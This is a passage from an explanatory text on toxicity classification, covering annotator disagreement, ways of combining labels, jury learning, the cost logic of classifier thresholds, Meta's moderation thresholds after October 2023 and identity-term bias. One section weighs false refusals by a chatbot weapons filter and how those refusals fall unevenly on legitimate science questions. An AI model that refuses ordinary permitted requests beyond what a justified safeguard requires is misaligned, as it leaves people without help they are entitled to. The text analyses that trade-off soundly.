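People who agree that a comment is toxic may still disagree about what to do with it. In the same survey, 30% of participants would never remove a comment from a platform, and about a tenth of these people had rated at least one comment "extremely toxic".

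#### Identity and experience

Kumar and colleagues estimated how each trait affected the odds that a participant would call a comment at least moderately toxic, holding the other traits constant. Being LGBTQ+ multiplied the odds by 1.64, so if 20% of other participants would call a comment toxic, about 29% of LGBTQ+ participants would. Having been a target of toxic content multiplied the odds by 1.48, while having seen other people targeted multiplied them by 0.78. Belonging to a racial or ethnic minority had a small effect, multiplying the odds by 1.13, and gender had no significant effect.

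Religion had the largest of these effects. Participants who considered it very important had 1.84 times the odds of those who considered it unimportant. Recruiting more religious annotators or more LGBTQ+ annotators would therefore tend to make a classifier stricter, though quite possibly about different comments.

In *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?* (2022), Goyal, Kivlichan and colleagues at Google and its Jigsaw unit compared ratings from three pools of young American annotators: African American people, LGBTQ people, and a control pool of people who were neither. Five people from each pool rated the same 25,500 news comments, two-thirds of which the researchers had chosen because they mentioned one of the two groups.

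For about 12% of comments, the African American pool's average rating differed from the control pool's by at least one point on a four-point scale, and the share was almost the same for the LGBTQ pool. The differences went in both directions, so they largely cancelled out in the totals. Overall, the LGBTQ pool was only slightly more likely than the control pool to call comments toxic, and the African American pool did not differ significantly from the control pool. The gap was clearest for threats, where the African American pool's odds of judging a comment to be a threat were about 1.4 times the control pool's.

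A developer who looks only at the totals could miss many comments that the pools judged differently. But the 12% figure probably overstates the effect of annotators' identity, because two pools of five similar people would also sometimes differ by a point. Comments that mentioned identity made up 71% of those with a large gap and about half of those with no gap. Annotators' identity seems to matter more when the comment is about identity, unless such comments are harder for everyone to judge.

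#### Beliefs

An annotator's beliefs can predict their ratings better than their race does. *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) asked 641 Americans to rate 15 posts, then measured their attitudes with questionnaires. One scale measured racist beliefs, covering denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. The higher people scored on it, the less racist they found anti-Black posts such as "Where is white history month?" (correlation −0.57), and the less offensive they found them (−0.51).

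Annotators' racist beliefs accounted for about 26% of the variation in offensiveness ratings, a figure obtained by squaring the correlation between the two. Black annotators rated these posts 3.85 out of 5 on average and White annotators 3.59, a difference that accounts for only about 1% of the variation.

The results were much weaker for posts in African American English (AAE), a rule-governed variety of English common among, but not limited to, Black Americans. Annotators' racist beliefs correlated at only 0.09 with rating these posts as racist, and Black and White annotators did not differ measurably in how offensive they found the posts. However, a second study with 173 annotators and 571 posts found that conservatives rated AAE posts as more offensive and racist. These modest links leave much of classifiers' tendency to flag AAE unexplained.

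Sap and colleagues also tested whether Perspective's scores were closer to some people's ratings than to others'. For anti-Black posts, its scores correlated at 0.29 with the racism ratings of people who scored high on racist beliefs, and at 0.17 with those of people who scored low. The difference narrowly missed the usual cut-off for statistical significance, and the researchers called this analysis a pilot. The result is a reason to test classifiers this way, but it is weak evidence that Perspective's scores reflected racist attitudes.

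#### From stereotypes to classifier errors

Davani and colleagues looked at whether annotators' views of social groups carry over into software. In their first study, the 857 people who passed the checks rated eight social groups for warmth and competence, then judged 56 contested posts about those groups from Gab, a social network. For each extra point of competence they gave a group on an eight-point scale, people labelled about 3% more of the posts about that group as hateful, and their odds of disagreeing with others were about 25% lower. The researchers suggest that people are more alert to attacks on groups they regard as capable.

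The second study used 27,665 Gab posts labelled by 18 trained annotators. The researchers measured stereotypes by how closely a group's name was associated with words for competence in ordinary written English. Annotators again disagreed more on posts about groups with a weak association. But the majority label for those posts was hateful *more* often, the reverse of the first study. Trained annotators may have been more aware of the groups that hate speech usually targets, or Gab's users may have attacked the weakly associated groups more.

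For the third study, Davani and colleagues trained three types of classifier on the majority labels, 100 times each. All three more often wrongly flagged posts that mentioned groups associated in English with coldness or incompetence. This pattern is consistent with stereotypes passing from people to software, but does not prove it. Gab's users may mostly mention some groups to insult them, in which case even correct labels could produce the same errors, as they did with Perspective.

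### Four rules for the same ten labels

Suppose a newspaper reports on a Jewish businessman's purchase and a reader writes, "Trust him to get a discount, with a surname like that." Two of the ten annotators are Jewish, and they call the comment toxic because they recognise an old stereotype about Jews and money. The other eight see a joke about haggling and call it not toxic. All ten were paying attention, and each would give the same answer again.

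| Rule | Result | Moral principle |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Not toxic | Everyone has an equal vote, and the larger number decides |
| Average | 0.2 | Everyone's judgment counts in proportion, including a minority's |
| Defer to the targeted group | Toxic | The people who bear the harm should decide |
| Keep all the labels | Two "toxic", eight "not toxic", and who gave each | No one's judgment should disappear before someone has to act |

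Majority vote gives a bad answer if the eight annotators would have condemned the stereotype had they known it. A small group will lose such votes almost every time. If 13% of annotators belong to a group and each comment goes to ten annotators at random, group members will make up the majority on fewer than one comment in 1,000. Majority labels can also be inconsistent. Different people usually judge different comments, so another ten annotators could label an almost identical joke toxic, and the classifier would then learn from contradictory examples.

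The average preserves the split between the two Jewish annotators and the rest, but it can hide how strongly people feel. On a scale from 0 to 4, two ratings of 4 and eight of 0 average 0.8, and so do eight ratings of 1 and two of 0. A comment that badly hurts two people therefore gets the same score as one that mildly irritates eight. Using the highest rating would avoid this, but it would let a single annotator decide the label. Kumar and colleagues considered using the highest rating but chose the median, because the highest rating often came from a single outlier.

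Deferring to the targeted group can also produce a more lenient label. It could keep "We fought hard for queer rights" from being flagged if queer annotators recognised the reclaimed word and others did not. But the rule fails when a comment concerns two groups. If a woman criticises her church's treatment of women, both women and believers can claim to be the affected group, and deferring to the believers could silence her. Two annotators also may not represent their group, since another two Jewish annotators might not have objected to the joke about the discount.

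Keeping all the labels avoids choosing too early, but the newspaper still has to publish the comment or hold it back. The rule also works badly when the disagreement comes from a mistake. If two of ten annotators are tired and overlook a death threat, it will look as if 20% of people find death threats acceptable.

The choice of rule matters more for some datasets than for others. *STABLEVAL* (2026) compared ways of combining human judgments to rank AI systems. On ConvAbuse, an abuse dataset whose annotators mostly agreed, every rule gave similar rankings. On MT-Bench, where annotators were rarely unanimous, a method that accounted for disagreement gave much more stable rankings than majority vote. A developer can check with little effort whether the choice matters for their own data by applying several rules to the same labels and counting how many results change.

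### Jury learning

The operator of a classifier can also decide openly whose views should count. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, built a system for doing this from Kumar and colleagues' data, which recorded the annotators' traits as well as their ratings. It works as follows:

1. The operator fills 12 seats on a jury by naming traits for each, such as "Black woman" or "conservative".
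2. Software picks annotators from the dataset who match those traits.
3. A model predicts how each of them would rate a new comment from 0 to 4. It uses the comment's text, the annotator's traits and patterns in that person's past ratings, much as a film service predicts what a customer will like.
4. The software averages the 12 predictions, repeats the process with 100 matching juries, and takes the median of their averages. A result of 1 or more means "toxic".
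5. The operator can see how the jurors voted and the smallest change in membership that would reverse the verdict.

If every Jewish juror would rate the joke about the discount 3 and everyone else would rate it 0, a jury with three Jewish members out of 12 gives an average of 0.75, and the comment passes. With four, the average is 1 and the comment is labeled toxic. The operator's choice of a single juror decides the outcome, and anyone who can see the jury's composition can object to that choice. With an ordinary classifier, the mix of annotators depends on who happened to sign up for the work.

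To see what juries people would choose, the researchers asked volunteer moderators from Discord and Reddit to design them, and 16 produced usable ones. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-White members as the dataset's usual mix, and 31.5 times as many non-binary members. Most said they wanted diversity or equal representation, so they were not trying to mirror the population. On average, their juries reversed 13.6% of an ordinary classifier's decisions, mainly on contested comments.

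The new decisions were closer to what the chosen jurors thought, but this does not show that they were better. The average error in predicting those jurors' ratings fell from 1.05 points to 0.62. Jury learning also narrowed the gap in error between Black and Asian annotators. The ordinary classifier's error was 1.12 for Black annotators and 0.83 for Asian annotators, and jury learning reduced these to 0.65 and 0.62.

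Gordon and colleagues acknowledge that an operator could stack a jury or leave out a group that ought to be heard. A platform could also blame the jury for a decision that its own staff had shaped. In an American court, both sides can challenge the selection of jurors, and the jurors then discuss the case. Simulated jurors never talk to each other, so a juror who recognizes a stereotype cannot explain it to those who missed it. The researchers recommend that operators publish the make-up of their juries, which would at least allow the public to challenge it.

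### How well traits and models stand in for people

Choosing annotators by race or gender makes sense only if those traits help predict how a person will judge a comment. *The Ecological Fallacy in Annotation* (Orlikowski, Röttger and colleagues, 2023) tested this with 5,002 annotators from Kumar and colleagues' data. The ecological fallacy is assuming that what is true of a group on average is true of each member.

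The researchers started with a model that learned each annotator's habits separately, then added a component shared by all annotators of the same gender, age group, level of education or sexual orientation. As a control, they assigned people to groups at random. For women, the average F1 score was 62.23 without group information, 62.25 with it and 62.41 with the random groups. None of the differences for any trait was statistically significant, so group information added nothing measurable once the model had a person's past labels.

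An annotator's traits help when an operator knows nothing else about that person, but become much less useful once the person has labelled some comments. In the jury learning study, knowing only an annotator's groups reduced the average error from 0.90 to 0.81, and learning about individuals as well reduced it to 0.61, so traits alone produced less than a third of the improvement. Kumar and colleagues saw a similar gap when they adjusted Perspective's threshold to fit different people. Adjusting it for each demographic group improved accuracy by 22%, and adjusting it for each individual by 86%.

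Orlikowski and colleagues tested one trait at a time, with American annotators and a broad idea of toxicity. They do not conclude that traits are useless, and they expect group membership to matter more when comments are about the groups in question. The joke about the discount is that kind of comment. Still, their result is evidence against assuming that any two Jewish annotators can speak for Jewish readers in general.

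Developers use models of individual annotators to preserve different points of view, including minority ones. *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?* (2026) found, however, that these models made larger errors for annotators who disagreed more with everyone else. The number of comments a person had labelled made no significant difference, so collecting more labels from dissenters may not solve the problem.

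A developer might instead replace the annotators with a general language model. Kraus and Kroll judged in 2025 that language models did not yet match human judges, but they relied on studies from 2024 and earlier, and current models are far more capable. Developers must still decide whose view the model should give. If one model replaces all ten annotators, it will either detect the stereotype in the joke or miss it, and the data will not show the two-to-eight split. Using several models may not restore the split, because models can share blind spots. Wang and Song's four models made many of the same mistakes on HateCheck.

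### The case for keeping individual labels

None of these objections justifies reducing ten answers to one and deleting the rest. Plain errors are a reason to clean the labels first, using test questions, repeat questions and a review of the most contested comments. Kraus and Kroll reject the view that every answer to a subjective question is equally valid, because some annotators were not paying attention. The finding that traits are a poor guide to individuals is a reason to store each person's answers, since group averages would lose most of the differences between individuals.

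The strongest argument for keeping individual labels is that the rule for combining them can be changed later. Anyone with all ten annotators' labels for a comment can calculate the majority vote, the average or the view of annotators from the targeted group, but the individual labels can't be recovered from the majority label alone. Individual labels also allow a newspaper to send comments with a two-to-eight split to a moderator and let software handle the unanimous ones.

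In prescriptive annotation, individual labels mainly help a developer find mistakes and gaps in the guidelines, while in descriptive annotation they are part of the result. In either case, better statistics will not determine which aggregation rule to use. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) points out that measuring performance for each group can reveal disparities but does not establish which outcome would be fair.

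Keeping individual labels also puts annotators' privacy at risk. Gordon and colleagues warn that details such as sexual orientation could leak, and that someone might identify annotators by matching the data with other records. A developer can reduce this risk by publishing the labels without the personal details, but outsiders then cannot check how often the rule for combining labels overrides annotators from the group a comment is about.

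## Thresholds: how sure the system must be before it acts

However a developer combines annotators' labels, the trained classifier only gives each text a score. Someone still has to choose the threshold, the score at which the system acts, and so decide how many acceptable comments it may flag for each violation it catches. This choice involves a value judgment, as the argument from inductive risk shows. When scores are calibrated, a short formula expresses that judgment exactly.

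### From costs to a threshold

Let *p* be the probability that a comment breaks the rule, C_FP the cost of a false positive and C_FN the cost of a false negative. Correct decisions cost nothing. If the system flags the comment, it is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FP. If it lets the comment through, the expected cost is *p* × C_FN. Flagging is the cheaper option when

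(1 − *p*) × C_FP < *p* × C_FN,

which rearranges to

*p* > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN).

If flagging an acceptable comment is as bad as missing a violation, the threshold is 0.5. If it is four times as bad, the threshold is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. Conversely, anyone who sets a threshold *t* on calibrated scores is treating a false positive as *t* / (1 − *t*) times as bad as a false negative, whether or not they have thought about it.

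Mistakes do more harm under some rules than others, so one platform may need several thresholds. If missing a death threat is 20 times as bad as flagging an acceptable comment, the threshold for death threats is 1/21, or about 0.05.

Suppose a site receives 100,000 comments, of which 2,000 break its rule, and its staff compare two thresholds. The figures are invented.

| | High threshold | Low threshold |
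|---|---|---|
| Violations caught | 1,200 | 1,700 |
| Violations missed | 800 | 300 |
| Acceptable comments flagged | 196 | 1,960 |
| Precision (share of flags that are correct) | 86% | 46% |
| False positive rate (share of acceptable comments flagged) | 0.2% | 2% |
| Share of all decisions that are correct | 99.0% | 97.7% |

The low threshold catches 500 more violations but also flags 1,764 more acceptable comments. It is the better choice only if missing a violation is more than about 3.5 times as bad as flagging an acceptable comment. Testing can supply the two counts, but someone has to judge how bad each mistake is.

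More than half of the flags at the low threshold are wrong, even though the false positive rate is only 2%, because acceptable comments outnumber violations by 49 to 1. Overall accuracy is even more misleading than the false positive rate. A system that flagged nothing would catch no abuse, yet it would be right 98% of the time, which is more often than the system at the low threshold.

### Who bears each error

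Removing an acceptable comment harms mainly its writer, and missing an abusive one harms mainly its target. The company that picks the threshold suffers only part of the harm from either error, so it may weigh the two errors according to which group complains more loudly or what advertisers want.

The harm from a false positive also depends on what the system does next, so a threshold that is reasonable for hiding a comment may be far too low for closing an account. Human Rights Watch found that Meta wrongly restricted pro-Palestinian posts and accounts in 2023. Some users lost a single comment, some temporarily lost the ability to like, comment or share, and others lost their accounts permanently. Each of these happened at least 100 times.

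### Meta's thresholds in October 2023

After Hamas attacked Israel on 7 October 2023, hateful comments from the region surged on Instagram. *Inside Meta, Debate Over What's Fair in Suppressing Comments* (Schechner, Horwitz and Purnell, 2023), a Wall Street Journal investigation, reported that Meta's managers made the automatic filters stricter, and later tightened them further in the Palestinian territories alone.

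A December 2023 letter from US Senator Elizabeth Warren's office gives the numbers from that investigation. Meta normally hid a comment when its system was 80% certain that the comment broke the rules. It lowered this threshold to 40% in part of the Middle East, and then to 25% in the Palestinian territories. *How Meta's platforms normalize anti-Palestinian racism* (Shtaya, 2023) lists the places where the 40% threshold applied. If the scores were calibrated, the thresholds imply the following trade-offs.

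| Where | Threshold | Cost of a false positive relative to a false negative |
|---|---|---|
| Usual setting | 80% | 4 times |
| Israel, Lebanon, Syria and Egypt | 40% | Two-thirds |
| Palestinian territories | 25% | One-third |

Seven in ten comments with a 30% chance of breaking the rules would be acceptable. Under these settings, Instagram would hide such a comment if it came from Ramallah but leave it visible if it came from Tel Aviv or Beirut.

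Meta did not deny treating the Palestinian territories differently. According to Ynetnews' *Meta struggles to police rules amid Israel-Gaza war*, its spokesman argued that more comments from Palestinians broke the rules, so the company needed a lower threshold there to get the same results as elsewhere. The 40% threshold had worked in the other places, but violent content kept coming from the Palestinian areas. Meta had used similar emergency measures in earlier wars and during the US Capitol riot in January 2021.

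Some employees objected on an internal forum for Muslim staff. Meta had publicly promised to apply its policies equally around the world, and one employee wrote that "what we're saying and what we're doing seem completely opposed". An engineer worried about introducing a new bias against Palestinian users, according to internal messages described in the BBC's *How Facebook restricted news in Palestinian territories*.

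The employees wanted Meta to apply one rule to everyone, while Meta wanted readers everywhere to see similarly little abuse. Both are forms of neutrality, but Meta could not provide both.

Under the cost formula, however, more abuse is not in itself a reason to lower the threshold. A calibrated score already accounts for how common violations are, so a region with more abuse will have more comments above any given threshold. Meta's defence needed a further premise, such as that each missed comment did more harm in the Palestinian territories, or that Meta's scores for Palestinian comments were too low.

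Either could have been true. Meta's tools did handle the Palestinian dialect of Arabic poorly, as Schechner and colleagues reported. But a classifier that handles a dialect poorly may also score harmless phrases too high, and lowering the threshold then hides more of them. The Intercept's *Instagram Hid a Comment. It Was Just Three Palestinian Flag Emojis* (2023) describes several hidden comments, including the one in the title and two made up only of hashtags such as #ceasefirenow. Meta replied that it hid the flag only in "offensive" contexts that broke its rules. These examples cannot show how common such mistakes were, or whether the 25% threshold caused them.

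The comparison with Israel had another weakness. According to Shtaya, Meta told its Oversight Board in September 2023 that it had a working classifier for hostile speech in Hebrew. The next month, it acknowledged internally that it had not been using this classifier on Instagram comments because it had too little data, so lowering its threshold could not have affected those comments.

Meta has published too little for outsiders to settle the dispute. In a reply to Warren in January 2024, it acknowledged lowering the confidence level and said that in nine days it had removed or marked as disturbing more than 2.2 million pieces of content in Hebrew and Arabic, without giving separate figures for each language. The Office of Elizabeth Warren (2024) then asked how many Arabic posts from Palestine Meta had restored on appeal and requested a list of every place where it had changed a threshold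 in the past five years. Meta later told the BBC that it had reversed its wartime policy changes, but did not say when.

### Why one threshold gives groups different error rates

Keeping one threshold everywhere would not have treated acceptable comments equally either. For example, two regions might have 10,000 comments each and a classifier that gives only three scores, 0.8, 0.3 and 0.02, all perfectly calibrated in both regions. In Region A, 250 comments score 0.8 and 100 score 0.3. In Region B, where people are angrier, 1,000 comments score 0.8 and another 1,000 score 0.3. The remaining comments in both regions score 0.02.

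| | Region A, threshold 0.4 | Region B, threshold 0.4 | Region B, threshold 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Violating comments | 423 | 1,260 | 1,260 |
| Acceptable comments hidden | 50 | 200 | 900 |
| False positive rate | 0.5% | 2.3% | 10.3% |
| Precision | 80% | 80% | 55% |
| Share of violations missed | 53% | 37% | 13% |
| Share of visible comments that break the rule | 2.3% | 5.1% | 2.0% |

At the same threshold of 0.4, the system is more than four times as likely to hide an acceptable comment in Region B as in Region A. The scores mean the same thing in both regions, but Region B has more comments that look like violations, and some of them are acceptable.

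Lowering Region B's threshold to 0.25 brings the abuse that readers see close to Region A's level, which is the result Meta said it wanted. But it also raises the false positive rate to about 20 times Region A's, so people in Region B who follow the rules are wrongly flagged far more often because their neighbours post more abuse. Equalising the false positive rates would require a higher threshold in Region B, which would expose its readers to even more abuse.

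This conflict is not a quirk of the invented numbers. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, studied scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend, and derived a relationship that holds for any yes-or-no classifier. If *b* is the base rate (the share of comments that break the rule), *v* the precision and *m* the share of violations missed, then

false positive rate = *b* / (1 − *b*) × (1 − *v*) / *v* × (1 − *m*).

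For Region B at the 0.4 threshold, this gives (0.126 / 0.874) × (0.2 / 0.8) × 0.635 ≈ 0.023, as in the table. If two groups have different base rates but the same precision and the same share of missed violations, their false positive rates must differ, unless the classifier flags no acceptable comments or catches no violations.

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) proves a similar result about the scores themselves, before anyone picks a threshold. In moderation, its three conditions would be that scores are calibrated within each group, that violating comments have the same average score in every group, and that acceptable comments also have the same average score in every group.

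Call the average score of acceptable comments *x* and that of violating comments *y*. If scores are calibrated, the average over all of a group's comments equals its base rate, so *b* = *by* + (1 − *b*)*x*. Rearranging gives

(1 − *b*)*x* = *b*(1 − *y*).

If *x* and *y* are the same for both groups but *b* differs, the equation can hold for both only when *x* = 0 and *y* = 1, which would mean the classifier is perfect.

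A company can still choose the measure that matters most for a particular action and defend the choice. It should also check the base rates, because they depend on the category definition and the gold labels. If annotators often mistake one group's harmless expressions for abuse, that group will appear to break the rules more often, and the error will seem to justify treating the group more harshly.

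### The Al-Shifa decision

Meta also lowered the confidence it required before removing content, separately from hiding Instagram comments. The Oversight Board, an independent body whose rulings on individual posts bind Meta, said this change covered graphic violence, hate speech, incitement and bullying in content from Israel and Gaza in every language.

The Oversight Board's *Al-Shifa Hospital* decision examined the removal of a video that an Instagram user posted in November 2023. The video showed dead and injured people, including children, after a strike on or near the hospital in Gaza City, and the caption condemned the attack. Meta's software removed the video without human review under a rule against showing internal organs. When the user appealed, the software rejected the appeal, also without human review, because the classifiers indicated "a high confidence level" that the video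 broke the rules.

After the Board selected the case, Meta said it couldn't tell whether the video showed internal organs. It added that even if the video did, the post should have stayed up behind a warning screen because the user had shared it to raise awareness.

The Board overturned the removal. It accepted that a crisis can justify temporary restrictions on speech, but held that safety concerns do not justify erring on the side of removing graphic content that raises awareness of potential war crimes. In terms of the cost formula, the Board thought Meta had set C_FP too low. Few journalists could enter Gaza, so wrongly removing a video deprived the public of information as well as silencing the person who posted it. Meta had withheld some of the account penalties that usually follow automatic removals, but this helped only the user, not the public.

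The lower threshold may not have caused this particular mistake. The Board said only that it "may have" made matters worse, and the high score at the appeal stage suggests that the old threshold might not have kept the video up either. The exception depended on why someone had posted the video. Meta's systems did not appear able to consider that when choosing between removal and a warning screen, and changing the threshold would not fix this. An appeal also cannot correct a mistake the classifier made with high confidence if a classifier score decides the appeal too. According to Warren's office, Human Rights Watch documented more than 300 cases in which users could not appeal an account restriction.

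Warning screens partly solve this problem, because adults can click through them. Suppose that, compared with missing a violation, wrongly removing a video is four times as bad and wrongly screening it is only a third as bad. If a screen prevents most of the harm, a platform could screen videos whose probability of violating the rules is above 0.25 and remove only those above 0.8. But this works only if screening is a mild restriction. Meta also stopped recommending screened videos to adults, and the Board found this disproportionate for posts that raise awareness of possible abuses.

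### Meta's move to higher thresholds in January 2025

Meta had still not restored its old thresholds by 11 December 2023. Just over a year later, it announced a general move in the opposite direction. Zuckerberg said the company would "require much higher confidence before taking down content". It would also stop scanning for less serious violations and act on them only after a user reported them. He described the result as a trade-off, an unusually open statement of the value judgment behind a threshold.

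Meta's figures are mostly about false positives. By August 2025 it had cut enforcement mistakes in the United States by more than 75%, according to its *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025). Later that year it began publishing worldwide precision, which was above 90% on Facebook and 87% on Instagram in *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), so roughly one removal in ten was wrong. By mid-2026 average precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram, according to the *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026).

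These figures come from people labeling samples of removed content. Meta says two people may review the same item, with a third breaking any tie, so its count of mistakes depends on a majority vote. Meta also says it wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content, but people post hundreds of billions of items a quarter. If they posted 200 billion, that could mean up to 200 million wrongful removals.

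High precision does not show that Meta chose the right threshold. In the example of 100,000 comments, moving from the low threshold to the high one cuts wrongful flags by 90% and raises precision from 46% to 86%, but it also raises missed violations from 300 to 800. A company that published only the first two figures would seem to have improved its system with no downside. Social Media Today raised this objection, saying that a company that removes far less content will naturally make fewer mistakes. It also noted a 20% drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment.

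Meta publishes estimates of how common violating content is, and reports that most have stayed steady. But measured bullying on Facebook rose in late 2025, and Meta attributed the rise largely to changes in reviewers' training and working methods, which affected how they labelled the samples. Such changes could also hide a real rise. Meta's new definitions of January 2025 also make comparisons with earlier years harder, because some posts that once broke the rules no longer do.

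Outside studies found sharp increases in abuse of politicians. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, analysed almost 8 million Facebook comments aimed at members of Congress (Hutchinson, 2026, *Meta's lax community standards have led to increased harassment*). It chose the 50 Republicans and 50 Democrats in the House with the most followers, and compared the six months before Meta's changes with the six months after. Abusive comments rose from roughly 24,000 to 78,000, and violent threats from 1,800 to 7,600 (KSL, *Violent threats against lawmakers surged after Meta eased content moderation, report finds*).

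*Meta Changed Its Speech Rules. Then Threats Against Politicians Skyrocketed* used an AI system to find comments that were likely to break Meta's *current* rules. It applied those rules to comments from both before and after the change, so the new definitions cannot explain the fourfold rise in threats. Classifier error could inflate the totals, since a false positive rate of 0.1% would produce about 8,000 false flags across the dataset. But such errors would affect both periods and are unlikely to explain the rise.

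A bigger problem is that the study had no comparison group. The later period began with a new president and a new Congress, so people may have written more abuse regardless of Meta's changes. Even if Meta's changes were responsible, the study could not separate the effect of the higher thresholds from the effect of ending routine scanning for less serious violations.

The Anti-Defamation League found a nearly fivefold increase in antisemitic comments on the Facebook pages of 30 Jewish members of Congress, according to The Jerusalem Post. The data cover 1 January to 7 April 2025, so they include only a few days before Meta announced its policy changes. Meta disputes that the changes led to more antisemitic content (The Jerusalem Post, *Meta rejects claims 2025 policy changes fueled rise in antisemitic content*).

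These findings don't necessarily contradict Meta's steady averages, because a few hundred politicians could receive several times as much abuse without visibly changing a worldwide figure. One would expect such increases after a platform decides to tolerate more false negatives, but it is unclear from the evidence how much of the rise the new thresholds caused.

### What a Perspective score of 0.7 meant

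The cost formula needs calibrated scores, but Jigsaw had adjusted Perspective's scores to a dataset in which half the texts were toxic. According to Hartmann and colleagues, researchers still often treated every text scoring above 0.7 as toxic, frequently without reporting or justifying the cut-off. The guidance that existed offered thresholds validated only for particular tasks and datasets.

On a forum where only 5% of comments are toxic, a threshold of 0.7 implies that a missed toxic comment is roughly eight times as bad as a wrongful flag. This is because the calculation that reduced a score of 0.62 to a probability of about 8% reduces 0.7 to about 11%. If 0.7 were the actual probability that a comment was toxic, the threshold would instead imply that a wrongful flag is 2.3 times as bad as a missed toxic comment. A moderator on this forum who thought wrongful flags were four times as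 bad would need a threshold of about 0.987.

Retraining a model can also change the effect of a threshold that stays the same. When Jigsaw retrained Perspective, users could not stay on an older version, and Jigsaw announced updates only in a group that it said could not cover them all. After one retraining, 49% fewer prompts in RealToxicityPrompts counted as toxic. The same retraining could have made a website with a fixed threshold of 0.7 much more lenient, and the website's staff would have had no reason to check whether the threshold still suited them.

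Perspective also read only the first 501 characters of a text, a limit its documentation did not mention. An insult after that point would pass at any threshold.

#### When one tool supplies both the labels and the grades

Researchers turned Perspective's scores into labels as well as decisions. Hartmann and colleagues describe a loop with three steps:

1. Researchers scored a collection of texts with Perspective and used a cut-off to label each one toxic or not toxic.
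2. They trained new models on those labels, including models meant to detect toxicity and systems meant to steer a chatbot away from it.
3. They tested the new models against Perspective's scores, or against benchmarks that Perspective had labelled.

Suppose that Perspective mislabels 10 texts out of 100, including "We fought hard for queer rights", and that its labels are then used to test new models. A model that copies every label, including the mistakes, scores 100%, while a model that labels all 100 texts correctly scores 90%, so a researcher who trusts the test would discard the better model.

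The cut-off makes this worse by hiding uncertainty. A text that scores 0.71 is labelled "toxic" in the new dataset, just like one that scores 0.99, and later researchers may not know that a small change in the cut-off would have reversed the first text's label. Hartmann and colleagues recommend using human labels for new evaluations where possible, or calibrated open models reported alongside them.

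The same risk could arise at Meta. The company said in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it was beginning to use AI to help measure how common violating content is, as well as to enforce its rules. If the measuring system misses the same kinds of abuse as the enforcing system, its count will leave that abuse out. Regular checks against human labels would reveal the problem.

### A false-refusal rate as a choice between harms

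AI laboratories face the same trade-off when they add a filter to a chatbot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses classifiers to stop people from getting help with chemical and biological weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), it reported that an early version would have increased refusals on real user traffic by 0.38 percentage points. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) gives a refusal rate of 0.05%, or one request in 2,000, for a newer design.

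Suppose a chatbot receives 10 million requests, 10 of them dangerous, and its filter refuses 0.05% of all requests, including the 10 dangerous ones. It then refuses 5,000 requests, of which 4,990 are harmless. Running the filter is worthwhile only if letting through one dangerous request is at least 499 times as bad as refusing a harmless one. That ratio is easy to defend when the danger is a weapon that could kill thousands of people and a refusal usually causes a few minutes' annoyance, but it would be absurd for a filter against swearing.

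An average refusal rate can also hide how unevenly refusals fall across users. If 0.05% of all requests are refused, but all the refusals fall among the 1% that concern biology or chemistry, the refusal rate for those requests is 5%. A virology student might run into the filter every week, while most users never notice it. An AI laboratory could reduce that burden by publishing separate refusal rates for legitimate scientific questions, or by giving verified researchers a different threshold.

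The two Anthropic figures measure slightly different things, but they suggest that better engineering can greatly reduce false refusals. A better classifier may reduce both kinds of error at once. But as long as some errors remain, the developer still has to decide how many harmless requests to refuse to stop one more dangerous one.

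## Errors tied to words that name groups

Changing the threshold does little to fix a classifier that scores harmless sentences as more toxic than real insults because the harmless sentences name a group. Researchers call words that name groups, such as "gay", "Muslim" and "women", identity terms. Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues reported in *Counterfactual Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (2019) that some toxicity classifiers rated "Some people are gay" as toxic and "Some people are straight" as not toxic.

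### How a name becomes a sign of abuse

Jigsaw's researchers traced the problem to the training data. Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, studied a classifier trained on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's talk pages. "Gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but in only 0.5% of all comments. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If the training data had the same proportion, the share of comments containing "gay" that were toxic was roughly

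0.03 × 0.096 / 0.005 ≈ 0.58.

The same calculation for other words gives very different results. The last column is approximate, because the published percentages are rounded.

| Word | Toxic comments containing it | All comments containing it | Share of comments with the word that were toxic |
|---|---|---|---|
| gay | 3% | 0.5% | 58% |
| queer | 0.3% | 0.06% | 48% |
| homosexual | 0.8% | 0.2% | 38% |
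| Muslim | 0.2% | 0.1% | 19% |
| white | 0.9% | 0.7% | 12% |
| feminist | 0.05% | 0.05% | 10% |

A model trained to predict these labels will treat "gay" as evidence of toxicity even if every label is right, though prejudiced annotators might make the effect worse.

In a long comment, other words can outweigh the name of a group. "I am a gay man" has few other words, and because toxic comments also tended to be short, its length may have raised its toxicity score too. The model could have learned to tell a description from an insult, but its training data contained so few harmless uses of "gay" that treating the word as a sign of toxicity did not reduce its accuracy much.

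### Adding harmless examples

To measure the problem, Dixon and colleagues wrote sentence templates and filled the blank in each with each of 51 identity terms. One harmless template was "I am a ___ person, ask me anything", and one toxic template was "___ people are gross and universally terrible". This produced 77,000 sentences, half of them toxic. Every term appeared in the same templates, so a difference in error rates between terms had to come from the terms themselves.

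They then calculated the false positive rate for each term *t* and added up the distances from the overall rate:

false positive equality difference = Σₜ |FPR − FPRₜ|.

A total of zero means only that the classifier treats every term alike. A classifier that flagged every harmless sentence would also score zero.

To correct this, the researchers added 4,620 non-toxic passages containing the worst-affected terms, taken from Wikipedia articles, to the training data. They added enough to bring each term's share of toxic examples into line with the overall share, separately for short and long comments. They assumed that published articles were not toxic, and in a check of 1,000 passages, 99.5% were non-toxic. For comparison, they trained another model with 4,620 random passages.

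| Model | False positive equality difference | False negative equality difference | ROC AUC on ordinary comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.13 | 36.73 | 0.960 |
| Random passages added | 77.72 | 36.91 | 0.957 |
| Passages with identity terms added | 52.94 | 30.73 | 0.959 |

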